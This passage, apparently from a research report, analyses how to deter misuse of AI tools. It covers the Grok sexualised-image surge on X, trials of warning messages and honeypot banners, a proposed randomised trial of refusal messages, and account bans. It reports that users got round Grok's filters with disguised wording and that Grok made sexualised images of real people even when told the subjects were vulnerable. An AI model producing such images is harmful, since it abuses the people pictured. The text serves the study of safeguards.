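Afterwards, software compares each student's marks on supervised and unsupervised work. An unusually large gap can lead to a viva, an oral examination in which the student defends the essay. Birks and Clare also suggest random vivas for high-scoring essays. These reduce the reward for cheating as well as raising the risk of getting caught, since a high mark for an AI-written essay makes the student more likely to face a viva.

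One unusual proposal is modelled on anti-doping in sport, where officials store athletes' samples until better tests exist. A university could keep every essay, scan it again years later, call graduates back to defend suspicious work and even withdraw degrees. A flag from a detector would only open an inquiry. In 2023 detectors were unreliable enough that one classified the US Constitution as AI-written.

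The measures would probably affect casual and determined cheats very differently. A student can easily sign a false declaration, so it can deter only those who would feel guilty about lying. The comparison of marks could also catch a student who has paid a ghost-writer, because it does not depend on how the essay was made. But it would also flag anxious students who do badly in exams, and vivas take up staff time.

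Birks and Clare present all this as proposals and call for trials, so they apply the theory without providing evidence that it works. Their assumption that would-be cheats know detection is unlikely already looks doubtful. They hoped that announcing future scans would change this belief, but in the student survey that Times Higher Education described, two thirds of respondents already thought a university would probably catch someone who submitted wholly AI-made work. Announcing more detection may therefore change fewer minds than Birks and Clare hoped, and the measures that make cheating take more effort may matter more.

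### Millions of images in nine days

Numbers are available for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has a public account, @Grok, on the social network X, which belongs to the same corporate group. Until January 2026, any X user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask @Grok to alter it, and the account would post the result in the same public thread. Grok also has its own website and app, where results stay private unless the user shares a link.

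What followed was a rough natural experiment, meaning that events outside researchers' control changed people's circumstances and allowed a comparison of before and after. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), counted 311,762 images posted by @Grok in the nine days before 31 December 2025. Over the next nine days, to 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many.

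The reporters used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of these images, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that researches online abuse, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and found that 65% were sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the sample contained 12,995 such images, which the Center scaled up to about three million.

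Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 41% and 65%. The Center included men and children as well as women, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither organisation measured consent. But AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes a separate sample in which 95% of messages to @Grok were replies to someone else's post, so most users were evidently not editing pictures they had just posted themselves.

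Several things changed within three weeks, and they worked through different mechanisms:

| Date | Event | What it may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 December | xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X | Less effort |
| 28 December | @Grok posts an apology for a sexualised image of two girls; xAI begins to investigate | Possible unannounced safeguards |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini | Imitation |
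| 2–3 January | France opens an investigation; Musk threatens people who make illegal content with consequences | Perceived risk |
| 8 January | X limits @Grok's image making to paying users (AI Forensics dates this to 9 January) | Effort and risk |
| 12 January | The UK regulator Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | Perceived risk, and access in two countries |
| 14 January | X announces a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes | The tool itself |

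### What set off the surge?

Sexual editing became easier in December, but that may not be why it surged. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), users could already ask @Grok to edit pictures from about April 2025. The new button appeared a week before the surge and took users to Grok's own website, whereas Conger and colleagues counted posts by the public account.

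Publicity is a better explanation for the timing. Musk's picture on 31 December showed people what Grok could do and suggested that doing it was acceptable, and each reply from @Grok then showed the trick to everyone reading the thread. Cornish and Clarke would class this as provocation, and one of their techniques for reducing provocation is to discourage imitation.

Most of the demand seems to have been of a kind that already existed. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. The sample overlaps with the first two days of the surge, so it is an imperfect baseline, but it suggests that undressing people was already a common use of the account when the surge began.

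Ease still mattered, because people would not have made millions of these images as a joke if each one had required software and an evening's work. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than an edited photograph, so the totals are not directly comparable, but they give some idea of how much misuse a free, one-line request can add to what enthusiasts were already making.

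### How casual were the users?

X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "adversarial users" had deliberately circumvented the safeguards with innocent-sounding words, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked, so users didn't need to circumvent anything. Both accounts can be true of different people, but the second fits most of the evidence better.

*Grok’d*, an analysis by the non-profit research group CIR, examined 1,625 abusive image requests from a single hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were near-identical copies. Copying someone else's request takes almost no preparation. Only six of the twenty most prolific accounts dated from 2025, so most of the heaviest users had not opened an account for the purpose. They made their requests in public, from accounts they had held for a year or more, which suggests they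 expected no penalty.

Yet the same analysis found that a substantial part of the abuse came from a small number of prolific accounts. Someone who makes dozens of requests in an hour is persistent, even if each takes five seconds. CIR searched by keyword and covered one hour, so it cannot establish how much of the total came from such people. The surge probably came from very many people who tried it once or twice and a smaller group who kept going.

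Musk warned on 3 January that users who made illegal content would face consequences, but CIR's sample from four days later shows that the misuse continued. The threat may not have been very believable, because it was vague and came from the owner of a platform whose chatbot was still carrying out the requests.

### Payment or a filter?

Publicly visible misuse fell sharply after 8 January. Conger and colleagues report that the payment limit significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't give a total for the period afterwards. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

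The number of people undressed very likely fell along with the share. For the number to stay the same while the share fell from 50% to 10%, @Grok would have had to post five times as many images in mid-January, and it reportedly posted fewer. Another figure from AI Forensics allows a rough estimate of the combined effect. Verified users, who were mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards.

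Of 100 images from before the limit, 53 would show minimal attire. If subscribers carried on exactly as before and nobody new subscribed, 22 images would remain after the limit. If 10% of those showed minimal attire, the number would fall from 53 to about two, or by about 96%. New subscribers would make the true fall smaller and a fading craze would make it larger, so this estimate only illustrates the scale and cannot replace a count.

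Payment and filtering probably did different parts of the work. Excluding non-subscribers would reduce the number of images almost automatically, but it would reduce the *share* showing minimal attire only if subscribers had always made fewer such requests. For payment alone to explain the fall, subscribers would have had to be at 10% all along and everyone else at about 65%:

(0.53 − 0.22 × 0.10) / 0.78 ≈ 0.65

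A gap that wide is possible, but nobody has published evidence of one. A technical change is more likely. In the week after X announced its block, Conger and colleagues found that @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. So users were still asking, and the system was handling their requests differently. Some of the abuse may have moved to clothing that researchers would not class as minimal.

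The announcement itself can't have caused much of the fall, however, because most of the fall had apparently happened beforehand. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced the block on Wednesday 14 January, and AI Forensics took its second sample on 13–14 January. X may have switched the block on early, or xAI may have added less publicised safeguards after it began investigating on 28 December.

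Even the payment limit does not isolate the effect of friction, because it raised subscribers' risk as well as their costs. CIR points out that billing details make a user traceable, and that a banned subscriber cannot easily return under another name. X accepted cryptocurrency, which can hide the payer, but CIR thought that even this would put off far more casual users than a free service would. Publicity also makes the effect of friction harder to isolate, because Grok was a worldwide scandal by 8 January and some people will have stopped out of shame, boredom or worry about the police.

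So the episode is good evidence that payment and filtering together can suppress casual misuse of a public account within days, but weak evidence about payment alone. X could have separated the two effects by introducing the payment limit in some countries a week before others, or by publishing daily counts of requests and refusals for subscribers and non-subscribers.

### The website and app stayed open

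Neither the payment limit nor the January block covered Grok's own website and app. CIR found that the website required no login, bank card or proof of age, and a CIR staff member was able to use it to alter a childhood photograph of themselves to show them in a bikini. A user who met the payment page on X could reach this free alternative in seconds. As with unlocked older cars, an unprotected option remained available, but here one corporate group owned both products.

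It is unknown whether users did move. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 Grok conversations and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, dates the conversations to 19 January. The images were also far more explicit than those @Grok had posted on X. But the website had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content since August 2025, so it had drawn people who wanted such images long before the limit. Outsiders can see a private conversation only if somebody shares its link, so the 2,000 are a poor guide to ordinary use. There is also no similar sample from December for comparison.

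Restrictions on the chatbot seem to have been patchy. It refused a test prompt from Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, on 20 January, the same day AI Forensics reported that it could still sexualise real people. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the curbs, the public account was producing fewer sexualised images, but the chatbot still made them on request, even after the reporters warned it that the subjects were vulnerable or would feel humiliated. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported WIRED magazine's finding that users were still making and distributing explicit images of celebrities with Grok's image generator. xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

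Regulators have not supplied the missing counts. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked X and xAI how many harmful or nonconsensual deepfakes Grok had made. X replied that, by 6 March 2026, it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI gave no figure for the website and app, saying it had no reliable way to produce one. If that is right, even xAI does not know whether private misuse rose when public misuse fell.

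In June 2026 the Commissioner upheld the complaints against X and xAI and concluded that they had not shown their new safeguards were effective. The burden of proof was on the companies, so this finding leaves open whether the safeguards work. Both companies disagreed with the finding and said they were taking all reasonable steps. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, and Ofcom had made no finding. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote in early December that the European Commission's investigation was also unresolved. An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect that same week.

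### How makers of sexual deepfakes began

Accounts from people who have made sexual deepfakes give a little evidence of what a particular person would have done if the tool had been harder to use, which counts of images can't establish. Flynn and colleagues interviewed one Australian who found a site through Google, and a payment page or a missing search result might well have stopped that person. Neither would be likely to stop another interviewee, who ran three dating profiles in his former partner's name, since he was willing to spend far more time than it would have taken to get around them.

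The interviewees gave these accounts after the fact, and it is convenient for an offender to blame how easy a tool was to use. Most of them had also used real sexual images to abuse people, so some might have gone back to doing that if the AI tool had been blocked.

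## Do warnings at the moment of misuse change behaviour?

Unlike a payment page or an identity check, a warning leaves misuse almost as easy as before and tries to change the user's mind. It costs very little, and a company can show it as soon as a request reveals what the user wants to do. For example, a chatbot that refuses to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph could add that sharing such pictures is a crime, or that the company keeps a record of every attempt.

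A warning could work in at least four ways. It could raise the user's estimate of the risk, remove the excuse of ignorance, interrupt an impulse long enough for the user to think of a distant penalty, or offer help to someone who wants to stop.

Most of what a warning does should matter little to a determined actor. A scam company already knows that fraud is illegal, needs no excuse and doesn't act on impulse. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022) tested warnings against cyberattacks in *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime*. They expected little effect on experienced offenders for similar reasons, and because such people probably earn a lot from their crimes. A warning can still raise the company's perceived risk, but only by telling it something new that it believes. "We are reviewing this account" might do that, but it would also prompt the company to open another account. Offers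 of help may be an exception, because a trafficked worker in a scam network might follow a link to a support organisation even if the managers never would.

### An experiment hidden in a fitness website

The best evidence that warnings can stop people comes from two Australian trials. The researchers built a men's fitness website, drew young men to it through social media and placed a fake advertisement among the real ones. Visitors didn't know they were in a study.

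In the first trial, reported in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022) advertised "barely legal" pornography as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. They randomly divided the 419 people who clicked into five groups. Of those who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the pornography site, compared with 50% of those who saw a message about police monitoring or criminal law.

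The second trial was closer to sexual deepfakes because it involved pictures of women the user might know. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Over seven months, 528 people clicked on the advertisement. One group went straight to the site's front page. The other two first saw a full-screen warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One of these two groups also saw a nine-second cartoon with the warning, in which police arrest a man who has uploaded a picture.

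| Group | People | Continued past the warning | Clicked "enter" | Share of whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | (none shown) | 61 | 60% |
| Text | 177 | 98 | 76 | 43% |
| Text and cartoon | 249 | 117 | 94 | 38% |

The odds of turning back were 2.0 times as high with the text warning as with no warning (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.2), and 2.5 times as high with the cartoon warning (1.5 to 3.9). The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

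The real effect of the warnings is the difference in the last column, which is 17 percentage points for the text and 22 for the cartoon. A company that looked only at the middle column could overestimate the effect of its own warnings. In the text group, 45% of people left when they saw the warning, but the unwarned group shows that many of them would have turned back on the next page anyway. People who continued past a warning were keener than average. About 79% of them clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the unwarned people who reached the same page.

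The trials measured only whether people clicked. Nobody uploaded a picture, some participants may just have wanted to see the pornography, and the researchers couldn't follow people who left to look elsewhere. The warned groups in the second trial also saw an extra page. A blank page with a "continue" button might have turned some of them away too, but no group was shown one, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from the threat rather than the interruption.

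Even so, random assignment rules out most other explanations, and both trials found effects of similar size. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, classes online messages of this kind as "Effective". But the participants had come to read about fitness and then clicked on an advertisement, so the trials mostly tested opportunistic behaviour and provide little evidence about people who set out to find such a site.

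The effect on teenagers is also in some doubt, because the researchers could not ethically recruit them. In a 2011 doctoral thesis that Prichard and colleagues discuss, adolescents expected less effect than adults did from a warning that police might be called. That warning concerned legal pornography, and one explanation was that the adolescents didn't believe it. Prichard and colleagues expect their own message to work better with 15- to 17-year-olds because it only states the law. An AI company that threatened to report users to the police for every rude request would probably lose credibility with teenagers quickly.

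### Intruders who leave sooner

The next group of experiments tested warnings on people who had already broken the law. For *Restrictive deterrent effects of a warning banner in an attacked computer system* (2014), Maimon, Alper and colleagues set up decoy computers and waited for intruders to break in by guessing passwords. Some of the computers then displayed a banner warning that intrusion is illegal and may lead to prosecution, and the others displayed no warning. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502.

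Intrusions were significantly shorter on computers that displayed the banner, but the banner didn't make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. For repeated intrusions, the effect on length was weaker on computers with fast connections, perhaps because those computers are more useful to attackers, who will take more risk to use them.

In what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, people who fear getting caught offend less often, less seriously or more carefully, but don't stop. The criminologist Jack Gibbs distinguished this in 1975 from absolute deterrence, in which fear keeps a person from offending at all. Prichard's trials looked for something close to absolute deterrence, at least on one website, and found it in some participants. Maimon and colleagues found none, but intruders did carry on for less time, which looks like a restrictive effect. Shorter intrusions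 may not help the victim, since an intruder who copies the same files in five minutes instead of ten does just as much damage.

Later experiments recorded what intruders did after breaking in. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, placed decoy computers on the network of a large American university and recorded whether intruders entered commands to explore the system or change file permissions. According to CrimeSolutions, the warning banner had no significant effect on either behaviour among intruders as a whole. Testa and colleagues did find that it made intruders with ordinary access less likely to enter these commands, but it had no effect on those with administrator rights, who control the whole machine.

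It is tempting to treat the intruders with ordinary access as casual offenders and the administrators as determined ones, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The researchers assigned the banners at random, but they did not assign the access levels, which may simply reflect which password happened to work.
- Password-guessing software often tries the administrator's account first, so that group may have contained more automated programs and fewer people.
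- An effect that appears in one subgroup but not overall is quite often a fluke.

In *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, Holt (2017) interpreted the results as showing that the banner didn't deter intruders, particularly those with administrator rights. CrimeSolutions rates warning banners on attacked computers "Ineffective".

A banner may make some intruders hesitate. ExecutiveGov, a US trade news site, reported on a University of Maryland experiment with a banner about surveillance. Some intruders entered no commands on their first visit. Of these, 38% of those who had seen the banner entered commands on their second visit, compared with nearly 50% of those who had not seen it. The banner did not significantly change the number of intrusions.

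Restrictive deterrence can also make offenders harder to catch. In slides titled *Evidence Based Cyber Security*, Maimon reports an experiment on 190 decoys. Some displayed a surveillance banner and visibly ran monitoring software, and intruders tried to erase their tracks on 78% of these, compared with 57% of the decoys with neither. The slides describe this as "2.67 times more likely", but 2.67 is the odds ratio, and the share rose by a little over a third. A separate comparison of decoys with and without the banner found no significant difference, so the result is uncertain. If it is right, telling intruders that they are being watched can lead them to destroy some of the evidence an investigator needs.

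A more concrete sign of risk seemed to have a bigger effect. In another experiment that Maimon describes, decoys on which an administrator appeared to be logged in averaged about 4 intrusions, compared with 18 where nobody seemed to be present. The apparent presence of an ordinary user led to no similar reduction. The slides give no margins of error, but the difference is large enough to be worth testing again. An intruder can dismiss a banner as routine legal text more easily than an administrator who seems to be working on the same machine.

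All these experiments are open to a criticism, relayed by Moneva and colleagues, that many of the "intruders" were bots, which feel no guilt or fear of prison. Bots would be present with and without the banner, so they would dilute any real effect and could partly explain the null results. Bots are a weaker explanation for the shorter intrusions, although unexpected text on the screen might make a badly written program fail early. A replication also found shorter intrusions, but a later study disputed the finding.

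In *Rational Choice on a Hacker Forum*, Stibbe, Ruiter and colleagues posted fake advertisements for stolen account details. Posts warning of account monitoring received fewer views, a result that bots are less likely to explain. So even people who visit a hacker forum seem to notice risk. But they may have chosen a safer target instead of giving up, since other posts were a click away.

### Advertisements for would-be attackers

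Police have also tried to warn people before they offend. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or game server with traffic until it stops working. Anyone can rent one online for around $15 a month, and many beginners don't know this is illegal. Police in several countries have closed sites that sell these attacks and bought Google advertisements that appear when someone searches for phrases such as "how to DDoS".

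For 14 weeks in early 2021, Moneva and colleagues rotated four such advertisements in the Netherlands, which Google displayed 71,475 times. When the advertisements appeared among the top results, people clicked on them at these rates:

| Message | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Social: attacks spoil games for your friends | 9.3% |
| Deterrent: attacks are illegal | 7.6% |
| Informative: learn more about attacks | 7.0% |
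| Reorienting: train and win fairly | 5.4% |

The social message drew slightly more clicks than the legal one, and the difference was statistically significant, but about 85% of new visitors left the information page immediately. Click rates are also a poor measure of deterrence, because someone who reads that attacks are illegal and closes the browser counts as a failure, while someone who clicks out of curiosity and then buys an attack counts as a success.

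*The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) examined seven online ad campaigns in six European countries. It compared the change in recorded attacks in each country with the change over the same period in similar countries without a campaign, to remove any shared trend. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks rose by 29.6% during one Dutch campaign and fell by 36.1% during the Portuguese one.

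The margins of error were wide, so this is not strong evidence that the advertisements did nothing. The estimate for the first Dutch campaign is compatible with a change in attacks ranging from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of nearly a half. The data also recorded the country under attack, not the attacker's location. In records from one attack service, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that figure is typical, a campaign that persuaded half of all Dutch attackers to stop would reduce attacks on the Netherlands by only about 24%, which this method could easily miss.

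An earlier British campaign had seemed more successful. Attacks on the UK stopped growing while it ran, whereas attacks on comparable countries kept growing. But the National Crime Agency was also visiting suspected beginners at home, and Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that these visits may explain some or all of the result. A police visit is a far more convincing sign of detection than an advertisement. Timing may matter too, because someone might see the advertisement weeks before an attack, while Prichard's participants had to get past the warning to continue.

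### A warning with a chatbot

The reThink project in the UK combined a warning with an offer of help. From February 2021, Pornhub displayed a warning whenever a UK user searched for terms that suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a chatbot with scripted replies, which explained that the material is illegal and directed users to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024), Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues analysed data up to August 2023, by which time the site had displayed about 4.4 million warnings.

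Over one year, 2,178,513 sessions triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of them triggered only one. The evaluators called these sessions the "desist group". They called another 5,637 sessions, about 0.3% of the total, the "persist group" because the warnings seemed not to affect the searches. In sessions with many warnings, prohibited searches made up a larger share of all searches, which suggests that these users had come specifically for abuse material.

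The large group of casual users who seemed to obey the warning may include many who would never have repeated the search anyway, since some of the trigger terms were ambiguous and sessions with a single warning contained about 25 searches on average. The very small group of determined users who seemed to ignore it could be considerably larger than it looks, because a session covered only one browser on one device. Someone who opened a new private window after every warning would be counted as several people who had each stopped.

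reThink had no randomised control group, which would have solved the first of these problems. Pornhub displayed the warning to every UK user whose search triggered it, so there was no comparable group that made the same searches without seeing it. The evaluators had hoped to use the months before the launch as a baseline, but their data began in July 2021, almost five months after the launch. Withholding a warning from people who search for abuse material would also be hard to defend, but randomly choosing which of two versions to show them would not raise that objection.

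The closest thing to an experiment was in July 2023, when the chatbot was off for about a month but the warning stayed. The share of searches that triggered a warning was 0.101% in July 2021, before the chatbot existed, 0.080% in July 2022 with the chatbot, and 0.088% in July 2023 without it. The share was lowest with the chatbot, as one would expect if it helped. But the three months were each a year apart, and the wording of the warning changed twice shortly before the chatbot went off. After the chatbot returned, the share of prohibited searches did not differ significantly from its level before the chatbot was introduced, although the period measured after its return was short.

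Prohibited searches became less common over the whole period, and Scanlan and colleagues plausibly credit reThink with at least part of the fall. Users may also have learned that those terms returned nothing and then changed their wording or gone to other sites, which the evaluators couldn't observe.

Very few people accepted the offer of help. About 2.8 million displays of the chatbot led to 1,656 requests for information, roughly one per 1,700 displays, and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website. The helpline identified 46 people who had contacted it after seeing the chatbot or warning. Some wanted to change their behaviour, while others were terrified that police were watching them or wanted to know how to remove the warning. Use of the chatbot peaked at 10 p.m., when the helpline was closed. These numbers don't measure how much abuse the service prevented, but the offer was easy to repeat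 and could matter a great deal to the few who accepted it.

### From warnings to refusals

None of these experiments involved an AI model, so we can only infer how their results apply to chatbots. The decoy-website trials suggest that a clear, believable warning could deter a substantial minority of casual misusers when they make a request. The intruder experiments suggest that people who persist may become quicker or more careful.

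A refusal also differs from a warning. Prichard's participants could ignore the message and click through, but when a model refuses a request, the user doesn't get the image or text, at least on that attempt. The refusal's effect on behaviour therefore depends on whether the user then gives up, rewords the request, opens another account or tries another service. The Grok episode provides little evidence on this, because Elon Musk's warning to users was a general threat on social media, not a personal message beside the request.

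Restrictive deterrence makes it hard for AI companies to measure whether warnings work, because a fall in flagged requests after a warning could mean that people have stopped or that they have learned what the filter misses. For example, a warned user might stop asking for nudity and ask for "a very thin wet dress" instead. The filter may then flag fewer requests even though the user is getting similar pictures. According to X and xAI, some Grok users disguised their requests in this way.

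### A test that AI companies could run

An AI company could settle much of this with a randomised trial in which the model refuses every prohibited request, so that nobody receives a harmful image for the sake of research. Only the message that accompanies the refusal would vary. Take users who ask an image generator to undress a real person for the first time. The company would assign each account at random to one of five messages:

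1. A plain refusal.
2. A refusal followed by a ten-second pause.
3. The same pause with a statement of the rule and the harm to the person pictured.
4. The same pause with a truthful notice that the company has recorded the attempt and will suspend the account if it happens again.
5. The same pause with a link to confidential help.

Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of interruption, and comparing each of the last three with the second would show the added effect of the wording. The main outcome would be whether the user tries again within 30 days, including by rewording the request or using a linked account. To catch successful evasion, human reviewers who don't know which message a user saw should check a sample of all later image requests, not just flagged ones. The company should count everyone it assigned to a group, including people who leave straight away, or it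 will repeat the mistake of assuming that the warning deterred everyone who turned back.

The trial wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose that 30% of users try again after the plain pause and that a good warning reduces this to 27%. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73) / 0.03² ≈ 3,550 users.

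Measuring the same effect among determined actors would take many more people. If they make up 2% of the users who trigger a refusal, each group would need about 177,500 people to include 3,550 of them. The company would also have to identify them by what they did before the trial, such as returning after an earlier ban. If it defined determined actors as those who ignored the warning, it would inevitably find that warnings don't work on them, much as Pogarsky's "incorrigible" students were unresponsive by definition.

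It would still be hard to measure whether warned users move to other services. A company with several products could at least track whether users it warned on one made the same request on another. This would have been useful when X restricted @Grok while Grok's own website stayed open. Researchers could follow people to a rival's model, or to an open-weight model on their own computer, only if those people agreed to be monitored, and determined actors are the least likely to agree.

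## What does an account ban achieve?

An AI company may eventually ban someone who keeps rewording refused requests. A ban is usually the harshest measure the company can take on its own. It can remove access to the service, punish the user, deter others who hear about it, and give investigators information about what the user was doing. The size of each effect depends largely on how much the account is worth to its owner and how much a new one costs.

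### Four effects of one ban

A ban removes access only until the user opens another account. OpenAI requires phone verification before developers can connect their own software to its models, but not to open a ChatGPT account. It lets each phone number verify up to three accounts, and it won't reactivate an email address it disabled for a violation. A banned ChatGPT user can therefore return more easily than a banned developer, though neither process would be much of an obstacle to a criminal business, which may also use stolen access.

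How severely a ban punishes a user depends on what they permanently lose. A subscriber with two years of saved conversations and work files loses a lot, while someone who opened a free account yesterday to make one picture loses almost nothing. A fraud group that expects bans will avoid keeping anything valuable in its accounts. A ban can therefore punish a long-standing customer for one lapse more heavily than it punishes a professional criminal.

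A ban can deter other people only if they learn of it. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, is directly between the company and the user. A banned user's friends know only what that user tells them, and if the user says that opening a new account took two minutes, they will conclude that a ban isn't worth worrying about.

Information comes from the review behind the ban, in which an investigator may learn what the person wanted, which other accounts belong to the same group and whether anyone is in danger. An account that was expensive to open is more useful here too, because a payment card or verified phone number can identify its owner, whereas a free account may lead only to a disposable email address. But after the ban, the company can't see what the user does next, and the user knows they were detected.

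### The arithmetic of coming back

Let D be the number of days a company takes to detect and ban an account, and R the number of days the user takes to return. Someone who always returns is active for a share D / (D + R) of the time. These invented numbers show how much that share can vary for a scam group:

| Days to detection | Days to return | Share of time active | Bans per year |
|---|---|---|---|
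| 10 | 1 | 91% | 33 |
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 183 |
| 1 | 30 | 3% | 12 |

If a group operates for ten days before each ban and needs one day to return, it loses only one day in eleven. If it still operates for ten days but needs thirty to return, perhaps because it has to find new phone numbers and payment cards, it is active only a quarter of the time.

A casual misuser who never returns also has ten days before detection, but the first ban ends the misuse, however easy it would have been to open a new account. Many people will fall between these two. If each account is detected after D days and a person returns after each ban with probability r, they will be active for an average total of D / (1 − r) days. With detection after ten days, that is about 11 days for someone with a 10% chance of returning and 200 days for someone with a 95% chance.

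The chance of returning depends on D. Suppose the group earns 100 a day from an account and pays 5 for a new one. An account that lasts ten days brings in 1,000, so the group will keep buying them. If the company caught every account within an hour, each would bring in about 4, and the group would lose money by returning. Fast detection therefore shortens the misuse and weakens the reason to come back. It may be hard where people have to read the messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

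The formula also assumes that the user has one account at a time. A group that keeps spare accounts can switch immediately, so R is zero unless the company finds the linked accounts and closes them together.

### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes its total number of bans every six months. *Platform Security* (2025) gives the figures for 2024, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives those for early 2025. The January version of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers late 2025, and Anthropic added the latest period in July.

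| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but this doesn't mean misuse did. Anthropic may have had more users, detected more violations or banned people for more reasons. In 2025 it described its bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. Since January 2026 it has also listed its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries it serves. A programmer in an unsupported country who only wanted help with a bug could be in the same total as a blackmailer. Anthropic doesn't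 break down the total by reason or say whether the new wording changed what it counts.

The number of bans also differs from the number of people banned, because one person can return and be banned again. Imagine 1,000 misusers, of whom 900 never return after a ban and 100 are determined actors who return within a day. If the provider detects each account after ten days, the 900 casual misusers would produce 900 bans in a year and the 100 determined actors about 3,300. Determined actors would be a tenth of the people but receive almost four fifths of the bans.

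The number of bans can also rise or fall when enforcement improves. In the earlier table, cutting detection time from ten days to one increases a group's bans from 33 a year to 183 and almost halves its activity. Delaying the group's return to thirty days instead reduces its bans from 33 a year to 9 and its activity by nearly three quarters. A ban total can't show whether bans are working without the number of people, the speed of detection and the rate at which people return.

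Banned users appealed about 3.5% of bans in both of the last two periods, but their success rate roughly tripled. Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Some users who didn't appeal may also have been banned wrongly, because an innocent person who can easily open another account has little reason to appeal.

OpenAI publishes no directly comparable figure. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the US reporting service for child sexual exploitation, but no total for bans. The CyberTipline reports show that enforcement can give investigators a large amount of information. OpenAI's threat reports count groups instead of accounts, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia,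 North Korea* puts the number at more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024.

OpenAI's European data aren't a good substitute. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, they cover only users in the EU, list warnings under suspensions, and can include several actions against one piece of content. OpenAI also deactivates accounts that it suspects have been hacked or whose users fail to complete a required identity check, so even a worldwide total wouldn't show how many people had misused its products.

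Google's closest figures are for advertisers. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025. Google attributed the latest fall to greater precision, saying that its Gemini model identifies the intent behind an advertisement better than older systems did. Advertiser suspensions have little to do with people who misuse Gemini, but they are a reason to read Anthropic's figures with caution. A company can present a rise in bans as tougher enforcement and a fall as more accurate enforcement, and either explanation could be true.

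### The second account at Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge attacker is the best-known example of someone returning to an AI service after a ban. OpenAI describes the case in O'Leary's letter to Canada's AI minister, sent 16 days after the shooting. The company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but decided not to refer it to the police.

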